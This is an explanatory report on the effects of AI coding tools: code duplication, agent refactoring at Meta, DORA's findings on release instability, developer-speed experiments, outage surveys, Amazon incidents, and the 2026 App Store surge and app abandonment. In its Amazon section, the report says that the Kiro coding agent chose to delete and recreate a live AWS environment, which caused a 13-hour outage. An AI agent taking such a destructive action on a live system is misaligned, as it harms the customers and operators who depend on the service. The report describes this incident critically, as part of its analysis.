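GitClear's 81% looks hard to reconcile with academic research. In the studies of projects that adopted Cursor or coding agents, the main estimates of the change in the duplicated share of the code run from −1% to +8%, all of which could be due to chance. Mao and colleagues found about half as much duplication in AI-written code as in comparable human code.

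Part of the gap arises because GitClear measures changes to code, while the adoption studies measure whole projects. For example, a team might add 20,000 lines to a project of 100,000 lines, 10% of which are duplicates. If 18% of the new lines are duplicates instead of 10%, the duplication rate in new code is 80% higher, but the rate for the whole project rises by only 13%, from 10% to 11.3%. A sharp change in habits can therefore take years to show up in a project's total. The adoption studies are better evidence about AI's effect because they have control groups, but they followed projects for too short a time to rule out a slow build-up.

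### Agents as refactorers

If AI can tidy code cheaply, a company could let duplicates build up and have an agent merge them later. The Software Improvement Group, which has a commercial reason to stress technical debt, agrees that AI tools can increasingly fix duplication, complexity and badly structured functions at low cost. But it says they can't fix poor architecture, because fixing it requires knowledge of the whole system and the business it serves.

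Early agents had mixed results when they tried to make code more readable. In *Do AI Agents Really Improve Code Readability?*, Horikawa, Horikawa and colleagues (2026) searched 1.38 million agent commits from the AIDev projects for words such as "readability" and "clarity", and found them in 0.3%. They then measured the code before and after 403 of those commits, all of which changed Python files. The code got longer in 71.5% of cases. Cyclomatic complexity rose in 42.7% and fell in 9.7%. The Maintainability Index, a score out of 100 on which higher is better, fell in 56.1%.

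The last figure sounds worse than it is, because the median fall was only 0.12 points. Leaving out a bonus for comments, the usual formula is:

index = (100 / 171) × (171 − 5.2 ln V − 0.23 G − 16.2 ln L)

V is a measure of size based on the number of symbols in the code, G is cyclomatic complexity, L is the number of lines and ln is the natural logarithm. Adding three lines to a 200-line file lowers the index by about 0.14 through the last term alone. If an agent replaced the bookshop's unexplained 1.2 with a named tax rate, the code would be clearer but one line longer, and the index would probably fall.

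The average fall was much larger, at 3.25 points, so a minority of commits lowered the score a lot. Horikawa and colleagues acknowledge that some of these commits may have added features as well as tidying code. They also did not measure the same scores for people's readability commits, so it is unclear whether people would have done better.

Stronger evidence that agents can refactor comes from Meta. Mockus, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Refactoring for Perfective Maintenance at Scale*, describe RACER, an agent that looks for overly complex functions, unused code and similar problems across the company's codebase, writes a fix and sends it to a person for review. They measured how much time engineers spent on each change, with an ordinary hand-written change set at 100:

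| Kind of change | Engineers' time per change |
|---|---|
| Ordinary change, written by hand | 100 |
| Code improvement, written by hand | 76 |
| RACER's fix, after an engineer edited it | 34 |
| RACER's fix, accepted as it was | 4 |

Engineers accepted 35% of the merged fixes without editing them. Mockus and colleagues estimate that RACER saved the equivalent of several hundred engineers' work over four months, after subtracting the work of building and running it.

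They then used difference-in-differences to compare how long engineers took to write later changes to files that RACER had refactored and to files that people had refactored. The time fell by about 22% for RACER's files and about 18% for the others, a small but statistically significant advantage of 5% for RACER. The study had no comparison group of unrefactored files, so the 18% may include improvements unrelated to refactoring. RACER may also have picked files that were easier to clean up. But the result is good evidence that its work was about as useful as human refactoring on the tasks it took on, which include the kind of tidying that GitClear finds programmers neglecting.

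AI refactoring may be least reliable on the code where companies need it most. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026) describes tests in which an AI refactoring counted as correct if the program still passed its tests, and as beneficial if its CodeHealth score rose. The paper reports that AI refactoring is more reliable on code that people find easy to work with, and warns that much production code may be "structurally unfit for reliable AI intervention". A team that lets its code decay and plans to have AI repair it later could find the repair harder than expected.

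People also still have to check the results. At Meta, review limited how many fixes RACER could deliver, and engineers faced a queue of proposed changes awaiting approval, which Mockus and colleagues call a "wall of diffs". The reported savings exclude the cost of RACER's computing power. Meta also had detailed data on code quality and more than 500 sets of written instructions for the agent, and Mockus and colleagues caution that companies without such data may save less.

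## Faster releases, unstable software and outages

Meta's engineers could not approve RACER's fixes as fast as the agent produced them. Any company that speeds up coding can face a similar backlog of reviews, and if people rush the checks to release features sooner, more faults reach users. The longest-running evidence on this comes from DORA, a Google Cloud research programme that has surveyed software professionals for more than a decade. In both 2024 and 2025, DORA found that people who used AI more worked on software with less stable releases.

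### What DORA means by throughput and instability

DORA studies deployments, in which a team puts a new version of its software into use. It asks people about the main application they work on and combines their answers into two scores.

| Score | Measure | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Throughput | Lead time for changes | Time from committing a change to deploying it |
| Throughput | Deployment frequency | How often the team deploys |
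| Throughput | Failed deployment recovery time | Time needed to recover when a deployment goes wrong |
| Instability | Change fail rate | Share of deployments that need an immediate fix or a return to the old version |
| Instability | Rework rate | Share of deployments that nobody planned and that respond to an incident |

Throughput measures how quickly finished code reaches users, not how quickly people write it. Suppose the bookshop deploys its new tax rate, customers receive the wrong refunds, and a programmer deploys a correction that afternoon. The first deployment raises the change fail rate and the second raises the rework rate. If an automatic test had caught the mistake before the first deployment, neither rate would have risen, because DORA counts a fault caught before release as a success for the team's checks.

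These scores rely on what people remember. In 2024, for instance, DORA asked roughly how many deployments in the last six months had been unplanned fixes for bugs that users could see. Someone who writes code but doesn't handle releases may be guessing.

### Fast teams were usually stable teams

For most of its history, DORA found that speed and stability went together. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2024) sorts teams into four groups by their answers:

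| Group | Share of respondents | Deploys | Lead time | Change fail rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite | 19% | Several times a day | Under a day | 5% |
| High | 22% | Daily to weekly | A day to a week | 20% |
| Medium | 35% | Weekly to monthly | A week to a month | 10% |
| Low | 25% | Monthly to twice a year | One to six months | 40% |

The fastest teams' deployments failed one-eighth as often as the slowest teams' did. DORA attributes both the speed and the lower failure rate to the same habits, especially small changes and thorough automated testing. A reviewer can read a 40-line change properly, and if it fails, the team knows which 40 lines to look at. A team that releases six months of work at once has thousands of lines to check.

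So the old finding does not mean that a team can make its software stable just by releasing more often. The pattern also had exceptions. In 2024, the "high" group deployed more often than the "medium" group, but its deployments failed twice as often, and DORA found that more than half of teams did not do equally well on speed and stability. AI tools could widen the gap between the two, because they help people write more code without making changes smaller or tests better.

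### Instability in the 2024 and 2025 surveys

In 2024, DORA estimated that a 25% rise in AI adoption was associated with a 1.5% fall in throughput and a 7.2% fall in stability. This surprised the researchers because respondents who relied more on AI also reported better code (up 3.4%), faster reviews (up 3.1%) and less complexity (down 1.8%), and similar improvements had led to better releases in earlier years. Product performance for users hardly changed (up 0.2%).

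The 7.2% is a change in the combined score for change failures and rework, so it does not mean that 7.2% more deployments failed or that outages rose by 7.2%. The 25% also refers to a score, based on how much each person said they relied on AI in general and for tasks such as writing code and tests.

DORA's next survey, of nearly 5,000 people, ran from 13 June to 21 July 2025. The resulting report, *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), linked heavier AI use to higher throughput and better products, both changes from the previous year's findings, but also to more instability. Of the ten outcomes DORA examined, only individual effectiveness was more strongly linked to AI use than instability was.

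DORA thinks throughput improved because the tools got better and because people and companies learned how to use them. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget he was not surprised that speed recovered first, since teams are always under pressure to move faster and "stability kind of comes second".

A change in the questions may also have played a part. The 2025 adoption score combined reliance on AI, trust in its output and how often people turned to it when they had a problem. A developer whose team had just suffered a bad AI-related failure would probably trust AI less and so get a lower score. High scores would then come disproportionately from teams where AI had gone well. This would make AI's effects look better than they are, so the remaining link with instability is harder to dismiss.

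DORA found no sign that instability did less damage where people used AI more. Instability was associated with worse products and more burnout regardless of AI use. This counts against some developers' argument that instability no longer matters much because a team with AI can fix a broken release within minutes.

It is less certain that AI causes the instability. In 2024 DORA described its results as effects, but in 2025 it called them comparisons between people, because a survey taken at one moment cannot establish cause. A team with a failing product may turn to AI for help with repairs, and a manager who pushes AI may also push unrealistic deadlines. Still, the link appeared in two separate surveys with different questions, and Google, which sells AI coding tools, had no commercial reason to want that result.

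DORA's 2026 work on AI does not update these figures. DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) is a guide to working out whether AI tools pay for themselves, and it relies on the 2025 research. It predicts a temporary dip after adoption, followed by growth, and attributes part of the dip to a "verification tax", the time developers spend checking generated code. Harvey (2026) still presented the 2025 results in *AI is an Amplifier*, a talk posted in October 2026. The prediction has therefore not been tested with newer data, and between 2024 and 2025 only throughput recovered.

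### How faster coding produces more failures

In most companies, a change is written, reviewed, tested and then deployed. If AI speeds up only the writing, changes pile up waiting for review. Chen and Stratton's records from 718 firms, which run to March 2026, fit this pattern. After firms adopted agents, developers added 30% more lines of code and opened 23% more pull requests. But the number of tasks finished and deployed did not rise significantly, and the data rule out a gain of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton attribute the shortfall to slower reviews.

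A firm can respond to the queue by waiting, which delays releases, or by checking less, which makes its software less stable. DORA also suspects that changes are getting larger. An agent can produce 800 lines in an afternoon, when a developer might write 50, and splitting that much code into smaller changes is extra work. DORA did not measure the size of changes in 2024, so this was a hypothesis about their size, based on its earlier finding that large changes are slower and fail more often.

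*Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025*, by Faros AI, which sells software that tracks engineering teams' work, reports that AI assistants were associated with 21% more completed tasks and 98% more merged pull requests, while companies' overall delivery stayed flat. In the same 2025 research, the average pull request was 154% larger and reviews took 91% longer. Twice as many pull requests, each two and a half times as long, would mean five times as much changed code, which is hard to believe of a typical team. A few enormous changes can inflate an average, so the increases are more credible than their reported size.

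Larger changes raise the share of releases that fail (the change fail rate), and more releases raise the number of failures even if that rate stays the same. The sample calculation in DORA's 2026 guide assumes that the rate rises from 5% to 6% after a company adopts AI, and InfoQ (2026) reports the resulting loss from downtime as $344,000. The table below applies both rates to a hypothetical team that doubles its releases.

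| | Before AI | Twice the releases, same fail rate | Twice the releases, higher fail rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases per month | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Share that fail | 5% | 5% | 6% |
| Failures per month | 5 | 10 | 12 |

Five of the seven extra failures come from volume alone. To leave users no worse off than before, the team would have to cut its fail rate to 2.5% or recover faster. If each failure used to last an hour, the team would have to end each one within 25 minutes to keep total downtime the same. A manager who watches only the fail rate would see it rise by one percentage point and might miss that users now face more than twice as many failures.

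Spotify more than doubled the number of changes it merged each month, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). In response, the company reviewed its quality controls, changed how it tests and monitors its software, and increased its capacity to return to an earlier version when a release goes wrong.

Records from CircleCI, which sells a service that builds and tests code automatically, show the strain easing in 2026. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*, in its newsletter Confident Commit (2026), describes oversized changes and broken builds at the start of the year. By August, across more than 22 million automated runs, the success rate on projects' main code had recovered from a five-year low, and developers were repairing broken main code sooner. Most teams still weren't delivering faster, because they were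 starting far more work than they finished.

CircleCI's earlier figures show that average team throughput rose by 59% in a year, but almost all of the gain went to the top 5% of teams, according to daily.dev's *5 key takeaways from the 2026 State of Software Delivery*. A failed automatic test is not an outage, and may have prevented one, but the recovery is still a reason not to assume that the instability DORA measured in mid-2025 will last.

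### Firefox's switch to six-week releases

Companies were releasing software faster long before AI could write it. In 2011 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, went from releasing a major version roughly once a year to releasing one every six weeks. *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?* (Khomh, Dhaliwal, Zou and Adams, 2012) compared versions from before and after the switch. Users did not encounter significantly more bugs after each release, and Mozilla fixed bugs faster, but the browser crashed sooner after people started it.

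Mozilla had to change its testing to get this result. Mäntylä and colleagues examined 312,502 runs of Firefox's mostly manual tests from 2006 to 2012 in *On Rapid Releases and Software Testing* (2013). After the switch to faster releases, testers concentrated on the riskiest features instead of running the whole set of tests before each release. Mozilla also hired more contractors because it had become harder to build a large community of volunteer testers.

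The Firefox studies show that a shorter release schedule does not have to cause many more bugs, provided the organisation funds testing suited to that schedule. But Mozilla's programmers were not writing code any faster, so each release contained less new work. A company that adopts AI may release more often and also put more code into each release, which would remove the protection that small releases gave Firefox.

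### Whether AI makes developers faster

If AI did not speed up coding, there would be little extra code to check. The best evidence on whether it does comes from randomised experiments, and their results depend heavily on the task and when the experiment was run.

| Experiment | Who took part | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, published 2023 | 95 programmers, each building the same small web server in JavaScript | 56% less time |
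| Cui and colleagues, published 2024 | 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company | 26% more completed pull requests |
| METR, published July 2025 | 16 experienced developers, on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well | 19% more time |

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, let the developers in its study choose their tasks, then randomly allowed or banned AI for each one. The developers expected AI to save them 24% of their time and afterwards believed it had saved 20%, but it had slowed them down. They had worked on their projects for about five years on average, so they already knew much of what an assistant could tell them. The codebases were large and had high quality standards. The developers mostly used Cursor with Anthropic's early-2025 models, which are far weaker than today's.

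In August 2025, METR began repeating the experiment. In February 2026 it reported that returning developers were about 18% faster with AI, with a plausible range from 38% faster to 9% slower. New recruits were about 4% faster, with a range from 15% faster to 9% slower. Both ranges include no effect, but METR thought the true gains were probably larger than measured, because some developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Others held back the tasks for which they most wanted AI, which are probably the ones where it helps most.

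METR therefore gave up on that design, and in May 2026 surveyed 349 technical workers instead. Respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, according to O'Reilly. METR's own researchers, who know how wrong such estimates can be, gave the lowest figures. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports that in a yearly survey by Atlassian, which makes project-management software, the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26%.

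METR's 2025 finding that AI slows experts down is out of date as a guide to current tools. Murphy-Hill and colleagues' finding that Microsoft engineers merged 24% more pull requests in early 2026 is a better guide, although their study was not randomised. METR's experiment still matters because its developers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Managers who judge AI by how fast their teams feel may promise features sooner than reviewers and testers can handle. One developer told DORA in 2025 that deadlines had shortened because managers expected AI to speed everything up.

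### Surveys that link AI to outages

*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports a survey in which 81% of engineering leaders said that, in the previous six months, their live software had had an outage or other incident "linked to" their organisation's use of AI coding tools. Undo, a company that sells debugging tools, surveyed 300 senior leaders in July and August 2026 at large American and British companies whose software is complex and critical to the business.

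The headline goes further than the survey question. An incident "linked to" AI tools was not necessarily caused by AI code, and "incident" covers everything from a brief slowdown to a total failure. The survey also asked whether each organisation had at least one such incident, and large companies have many incidents of all kinds. If a company has ten incidents in six months, and AI helped to write the code behind 15% of all incidents, the chance that at least one involves AI code is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%. A survey like this could therefore produce a figure close to 81% even if AI were less prone to faults than people.

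Other companies that sell tools for checking or repairing code have published similar numbers. Qodo's *The AI Coding Paradox*, a survey of 500 American engineers and managers, reports that 89% of organisations have had an AI-related production incident. New Relic's *The 2026 State of AI Coding Report* (2026) and Lightrun's *The State of AI-Powered Engineering 2026* (2026) come from firms that sell tools for monitoring and debugging live software.

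| Sponsor | Result | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Undo, as Stokel-Walker reports | 81% had an incident linked to AI tools in six months | How many incidents, and how many without AI |
| Qodo | 89% had an AI-related production incident | The same, and how serious they were |
| New Relic | 78% report more incidents once AI code is in use | How many more |
| Lightrun | 43% of AI-generated code needs manual debugging after release | How much human code does |

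New Relic's summary also shows how such figures can become exaggerated when they are repeated. A heading on its page reads "78% more incidents", but the sentence beneath it states that 78% of respondents report more incidents. The heading could be badly wrong even if that sentence is true, because each of those respondents might have seen only one extra incident.

Most respondents to New Relic's survey rated AI code above human code at review, yet most also reported more incidents after it went live. This matches DORA's pattern of better-rated code and less stable releases. The invented checksum in Tufano and colleagues' paper is an example of a fault that looks fine to a reviewer, but a larger volume of code could produce the same contrast without any hidden faults.

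The other answers in Undo's survey are more informative than its headline. Among the leaders, 79% said their releases were no faster than before AI, which agrees with the firm records that Chen and Stratton analysed and with CircleCI's logs. The leaders also estimated that 35% of AI-generated code reaches users before the team fully understands it. This lack of understanding, known as cognitive debt, would make an outage last longer.

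### Amazon's incidents and the October 2025 outage

Surveys cannot show what happened in any one failure. The best-known cases are at Amazon, where the press and the company disagree about how much AI contributed to them.

The first was in December 2025. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that a service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, had gone down for 13 hours after engineers let Kiro, the company's coding agent, make changes to it. According to the newspaper, the agent decided to delete and recreate the environment in which the service ran. The outage affected Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one region in mainland China.

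Amazon replied that the cause was user error, not AI. It said an engineer had broader access rights than intended, and that the same mistake could have happened with any other tool or by hand. It also said it had received no customer enquiries about the interruption, and denied the newspaper's report of a second AI-related outage at AWS. Afterwards it began requiring a second person's review before anyone gets access to live systems.

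Both accounts can be true. The access rights explain how the agent was able to delete the environment, but not why it did. A person with the same rights could have done it too, though most engineers would hesitate before deleting a service that customers were using. Nobody has suggested that the code Kiro wrote was faulty, so the case is little evidence about the quality of AI-written code. It mainly shows the danger of letting an agent act on a live system without the checks that people normally face.

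In a second, more visible case, Amazon's shopping site failed for several hours on 5 March 2026, leaving many customers unable to check out. Amazon blamed a software deployment. Days later the *Financial Times* reported that an internal briefing note for a meeting of engineers described a run of serious incidents and listed changes made with generative AI among the contributing factors.

Amazon again disputed the link, stating that only one of the incidents under review had involved an AI tool and that none had involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer had followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an out-of-date internal wiki. Outsiders cannot check this because Amazon has not published the full reviews. But its account still describes a way for AI to cause an outage without writing code. An experienced colleague might have known that the wiki page was old, whereas the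 tool presented its contents as current.

The much larger AWS outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 had a different cause, which Amazon has published in detail. It began with DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services and thousands of companies depend on, in the company's Northern Virginia region. Programs find DynamoDB through an entry in the internet's address book, the domain name system (DNS). Amazon uses automation to keep that entry up to date:

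1. One program regularly draws up a new plan, listing the network addresses that the entry should contain.
2. Three copies of a second program apply the plans. There are three so that the system keeps working if one fails.
3. On 19 October one copy ran unusually slowly. While it was still working through an old plan, another copy applied a newer one and began deleting plans that were out of date.
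4. The slow copy then overwrote the new plan with its old one, just before the clean-up deleted that old plan. This left the entry for DynamoDB empty.
5. The automation could not repair the empty entry, so engineers had to correct it by hand.

Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. The fault had gone unnoticed in the automation until one copy ran slowly at the wrong moment. DynamoDB was unreachable for almost three hours, and the failures this caused lasted until the following afternoon. Amazon did not mention any AI tool in its explanation.

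A race condition is hard to find by reading code or running ordinary tests, whoever wrote the code, because the program works correctly almost every time. If an AI assistant had helped write that automation, the outage would have counted as AI-linked in a survey like Undo's, even if a person would have made the same mistake without it.

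## The surge of new apps in 2026 and whether they are maintained

Amazon had engineers on hand to correct DynamoDB's empty address entry the same night, but a small phone app often depends on one person, and if that person loses interest, nobody fixes its bugs. People are releasing new apps at a record pace, and AI tools let people publish software they may lack the skill or desire to maintain.

Developers published 235,800 new apps in Apple's App Store in the first quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Sensor Tower estimates reported by the technology news site The Information. TechSpot (2026) reports that the total for the year reached almost 560,000 by the end of June. *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026* (Mendes, 2026) reports that this was double the number in the first half of 2025.

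| Period | New apps in the App Store | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 (the previous record) | 890,000 | – |
| 2022 (the low point) | about 420,000 | – |
| 2024 | about 460,000 | – |
| 2025 | about 600,000 | +30% |
| January to March 2026 | 235,800 | +84% |
| April to June 2026 | about 324,000 | about +110% |

The figures for 2024 and for April to June 2026 are calculated from Sensor Tower's other estimates. By the same calculation, developers published about as many new apps in those three months as in the whole second half of 2025, so growth was still speeding up.

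Appfigures, another firm that tracks the app market, gave a different estimate of the first-quarter rise, 60%, according to MacStories' *Coding Agents Are Reshaping the App Store* (2026). MacStories, a site that reviews apps, advises some scepticism about such reports but thinks the boom is real. Both estimates show a very large rise, and the exact percentage matters little for what follows.

### Why the link to AI tools is an inference

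Sensor Tower doesn't track which tools people used to build the apps it counts. The Information calls AI coding tools only the "likely" cause of the surge. Apple's yearly report on how it polices its store, *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026), says AI tools "drive a surge in app submissions" but doesn't estimate how many apps people made with them.

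The argument rests largely on timing. The yearly number of new apps fell by 48% between 2016 and 2024, then jumped in 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code and OpenAI released its Codex agent. Late that year, around the release of a stronger Claude model, MacStories noticed an unusual number of developers writing in to promote new apps, and the pace had increased by early 2026.

The timing alone is weak evidence that AI coding tools caused the surge. Developers set the 2016 record without any AI, and the recovery from the 2022 low began before coding agents came into use. Some of the new apps may also be AI products, such as chatbots or image generators, whose developers wrote the code themselves. Obelisk Club's *App Store 2026 in numbers* (2026) analyzed 178,637 apps that appeared in the store's charts in October and November 2026 and found that 9.8% mentioned AI in their name or the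 start of their description. That is too few to explain a doubling, unless new apps are far more likely than charting ones to offer AI features.

Stronger evidence comes from following individual developers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked more than 100,000 people on GitHub between 2022 and 2026. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with someone who had been about as active in the same week one year earlier. The earlier date makes undetected AI use in the comparison group less likely.

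| What the developer produced | Average rise after adopting completion tools and agents |
|---|---|
| Commits | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases | 30% |

The gains shrink at each step, as they did in the firms Chen and Stratton studied. But a 30% rise in releases is still good evidence that AI tools lead to more published software.

Even if every existing developer had adopted all these tools and released 30% more, the number of new apps on the App Store would not have risen by 84%. Newcomers are the obvious candidates for the rest, since Demirer and colleagues studied people who were already active on GitHub. TechSpot attributes the surge mainly to people with little or no coding experience. MacStories credits both newcomers and experienced developers who now release apps more often. Apple reports that 306,000 new developers joined in 2025, but not how many of them used AI.

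Demirer and colleagues also counted new apps in four marketplaces. The numbers accelerated sharply in Apple's store and in Google's store for Chrome extensions, rose more mildly in Google Play, which sells Android apps, and barely changed on SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs. AI tools can write Android apps too, so they alone do not explain why Apple's store grew so much faster than Google Play.

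### More apps, but no more use

Downloads have not kept pace with the number of new apps. App Store downloads rose by 3% in 2025 and 2% in the first half of 2026, according to TechSpot. *AI應用顛覆App市場生態 ChatGPT躍全球營收冠軍、手遊面臨挑戰* (吳, 2026), a Taiwanese news article on Sensor Tower's data, reports 37.6 billion app downloads worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, 0.1% more than a year earlier.

Those totals include old apps, so they can't show how the new ones fared. Demirer and colleagues measured how much each month's new apps were used in their first three months. They counted installations in the two Google stores and ratings in Apple's store, where they could not see downloads. They had no such measure for SourceForge. Total use of new apps did not rise in any of the three stores, even though there were many more new apps. The share of new apps with almost no users rose, which meant, for example,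 fewer than ten ratings in Apple's store or no more than 100 installations on Google Play.

Suppose 100 new apps get a million downloads in total, an average of 10,000 each. If 184 apps share the same million, the average falls to about 5,400. The typical app will get far fewer than the average, because a handful of popular apps get most of the downloads.

Demirer and colleagues offer two explanations and cannot tell which is right. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer than three months to find and adopt good ones. A summary by MIT Sloan, the business school where Demirer works, quotes the researchers' view that developers must still "test, polish, and iterate toward market fit". AI reduces the work of making a first version, but a developer who publishes it without further work will probably end up with an app that nobody uses.

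### Copies, faulty apps and Apple's rejections

The evidence that app quality has fallen is mostly complaints. TechSpot describes social media users objecting to AI-generated clones of established apps, and media reports of new apps that mishandle private data or do not work as advertised. Nobody in these accounts has counted the bad apps or compared them with those of earlier years, when the App Store also had plenty.

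Apple's figures for 2025 are more precise:

| Apple's app review in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Submissions reviewed | over 9.1 million |
| Submissions rejected | over 2 million (about 22%) |
| Rejected submissions that were new apps | over 1.2 million |
| Rejected submissions that were updates | nearly 800,000 |
| Rejected for breaking privacy rules | over 443,000 |
| Rejected as copies, spam or misleading | over 371,000 |
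| Apps removed because they changed into a fraud after approval | nearly 59,000 |

In 2025, Apple rejected about twice as many new-app submissions as there were new apps in the store. That count includes repeat rejections of the same app, so a developer who is turned down three times before correcting a mistake adds three to it. The figures also cover only 2025, before the fastest growth in new apps, and one year's rejection rate cannot show whether submissions are getting worse. Apple publishes the figures as evidence that its store is safe, so it has a reason to emphasize how much it blocks.

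The main evidence on the other side comes from MacStories, whose editors see many apps before the public does. They judged that the mix of quality apps "hasn't suffered meaningfully" during the surge. They had always received a good number of poor apps and expected the proportion to grow, but it did not. They acknowledged that they might be insulated from the worst apps, which seems likely, because someone who generates a simple app in an afternoon is less likely to write to a review site than someone who cares about the product.

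By October 2026, Glenn Fleishman, another writer who receives such pitches, had become wearier of them. *Sorry, new developers, it's vibecodetown* (Six Colors, 2026) describes three to five emails a day about new apps, many apparently written by chatbots to promote software that was itself vibe-coded. Fleishman, who has made an app with AI and does not argue that such apps are bad, complains that a serious developer who intends to support an app "for years to come" now looks much like everyone else. Buyers also have trouble identifying these developers, since the first version of an app gives little sign of whether it will be maintained.

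So far, ratings provide little evidence about the surge. Obelisk Club found that, among charting apps with at least 50 ratings, those from independent developers averaged 4.41 stars, the same as those from larger publishers. That is mildly reassuring about small developers, but most of the worry concerns apps with too few users to collect 50 ratings.

The volume of submissions may also slow the maintenance of older apps, because updates go through the same review as new apps. In October 2026, Mobilegamer.biz's *App Store review times are being dragged down* (2026) reported that several small and mid-sized game studios had waited weeks for approvals that used to take 24 to 48 hours. The studios had not seen a similar delay at Google. Apple had earlier denied that reviews were slower and told the *New York Times* that it approved 90% of apps within 48 hours. Both accounts could be accurate,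 because at the 2025 rate of 9.1 million submissions a year, the remaining 10% would be about 17,500 a week, which might well include these studios' bug fixes.

### When an app counts as abandoned

A usable rule is that software is abandoned if it has gone twelve months without an update. For an app, that means a new version in the store, and for a repository, a commit. Coelho and Valente used one year without commits in their research on GitHub projects, as Malviya Thakur, Vasilescu and Mockus (2026), in *Beyond the Grave*, note. Other researchers have used anything from six months to two years, and the choice makes a big difference:

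| Time without an update | Apps in the App Store's charts, November 2026 | Scientific repositories, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 29.1% | 63.7% |
| Twelve months | 20.3% | – |
| Three years | 9.8% | 44.4% |

The repository figures give a base rate from before coding agents. They come from July 2023 data on about 18,000 open-source projects for scientific work. A twelve-month cutoff would class between 44% and 64% of them as inactive, so people in this field were leaving around half of all public projects untouched for a year or more before AI could have had much to do with it. Scientific software may be unusual, since researchers often move on when a grant ends.

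The app figures come from Obelisk Club, which makes apps itself, and are a rougher guide. Although they date from November 2026, they mostly describe older software. Any app that had gone a year without an update by then must have come out before November 2025, and the 9.8% that had gone over three years were last updated before November 2023. The charts also leave out apps that hardly anyone downloads, whose makers have the least reason to keep working on them. The share for the whole store is therefore probably above 20%.

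Some inactive projects are later revived. Malviya Thakur and colleagues found 12,570 scientific projects that met the six-month rule in August 2023, and 2,984 of them (24%) later received new commits. They examined 750 of the revived projects, mostly the more popular ones. Of these, about 28% recovered for good, and another 32% recovered and then declined again. In 11.5% of cases, the apparent revival was routine changes by an automated program or a single burst of activity.

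Other projects go quiet because they are finished. Malviya Thakur and colleagues could not tell from the repository why work had stopped on just over half of the 750 projects. Among the rest, 156 had paused after completing a set of features or reaching a milestone, and 29 had stopped once the research was done. Some types of app also need fewer updates than others. Obelisk Club found that 36.3% of charting book apps in the App Store had gone a year without an update, against 10.9% of finance apps, which have to keep up with new security threats and rules.

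The twelve-month rule will therefore wrongly count some finished apps as neglected. It will also miss some neglected apps, because a developer can change an icon once a year without fixing any bugs. The rule works best for comparing groups of similar software, where these errors should be about equally common in each group.

### What an 84% rise in new apps does to the number abandoned

More apps can mean more abandoned software, even if AI does not make people less willing to maintain what they build. The example below uses invented numbers.

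| Invented example | Before the surge | 84% more apps, same share abandoned | 84% more apps, higher share abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| New apps in a year | 100,000 | 184,000 | 184,000 |
| Share abandoned two years later | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| Abandoned apps | 40,000 | 73,600 | 92,000 |
| Maintained apps | 60,000 | 110,400 | 92,000 |

If the share of new apps that are abandoned stays at 40%, the number of abandoned apps rises by 84%, in line with the number of new apps. For the number of abandoned apps to stay at 40,000, the share would have to fall to about 22%. If the share rose to 50%, the number would rise by 130%.

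The number of maintained apps also rises, by 84% in the middle column and 53% in the last. Someone who wants a good sleep tracker would have more maintained ones to choose from, but also more neglected ones to avoid. A claim that AI has "left more projects unmaintained" can therefore be true even if each app is as likely to receive updates as before.

The harm also depends on how many people use the abandoned apps. If the surge consists largely of apps with fewer than ten ratings, as the results from Demirer and colleagues suggest, most abandoned apps will have few users. One neglected app with a million users could do more damage than all of those apps together. Weighting the count by users would make it more informative, but that requires data on how many people still have each app installed.

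### Why nobody can count the 2026 apps yet

Under the rule, an app counts as abandoned after twelve months without an update. In early December 2026, no app released that year can count as abandoned, even if its maker has stopped working on it. An app released on 1 January 2026 and never updated will reach twelve months on 1 January 2027. By the end of June 2027, the 560,000 apps from the first half of 2026 can be classified, though only those never updated since release will count as abandoned.

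Even then, the first count will be too low. Of 100 apps released on the same day, suppose 20 never get an update and another 20 get updates for six months before their makers drop them. After twelve months, 20 apps count as abandoned under the rule, and after eighteen months, 40 do. A fair comparison would measure the 2026 apps and an earlier year's apps at the same age, say two years after release.

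A surge of new apps lowers the overall share of abandoned apps, even if maintenance hasn't improved. If a store has 100 old apps and 20 are abandoned, the share is 20%. If 84 new apps are added, none of them abandoned, it drops to 11%. The same effect lowers Obelisk Club's figure of 20.3%. If a quarter of the apps in its sample were less than a year old, the share among the older ones would be 27%.

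Apple could distort later counts too by removing neglected apps. In June 2026 it tightened its rules on low-effort apps, according to MacRumors' *App Store Review Guidelines*. In overcrowded categories, it may now remove apps that developers do not update or improve, or that do not attract customers. If Apple enforces this widely, the share of remaining apps that are abandoned will fall because the worst cases have been removed. Researchers would need to save regular lists of the store's apps, as Demirer and colleagues did for their study of new apps, and check which apps had disappeared.

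### Tests in vibe-coded projects

The 2026 apps are too new to show whether they will be maintained, so the best available evidence is how well people prepare vibe-coded projects for later changes. Automatic tests matter most, because they let someone who returns to a program after a year, or takes it over from a stranger, change the code and see at once whether something has broken.

*Do Vibe-Coded Projects Contain Tests?* (Hora, Montandon and Petrillo, 2026) examines 335 GitHub projects that have at least five stars and whose owners described them as vibe-coded. It compares them with 335 ordinary projects of similar age, size, popularity and programming language, and with groups of the most popular projects on GitHub.

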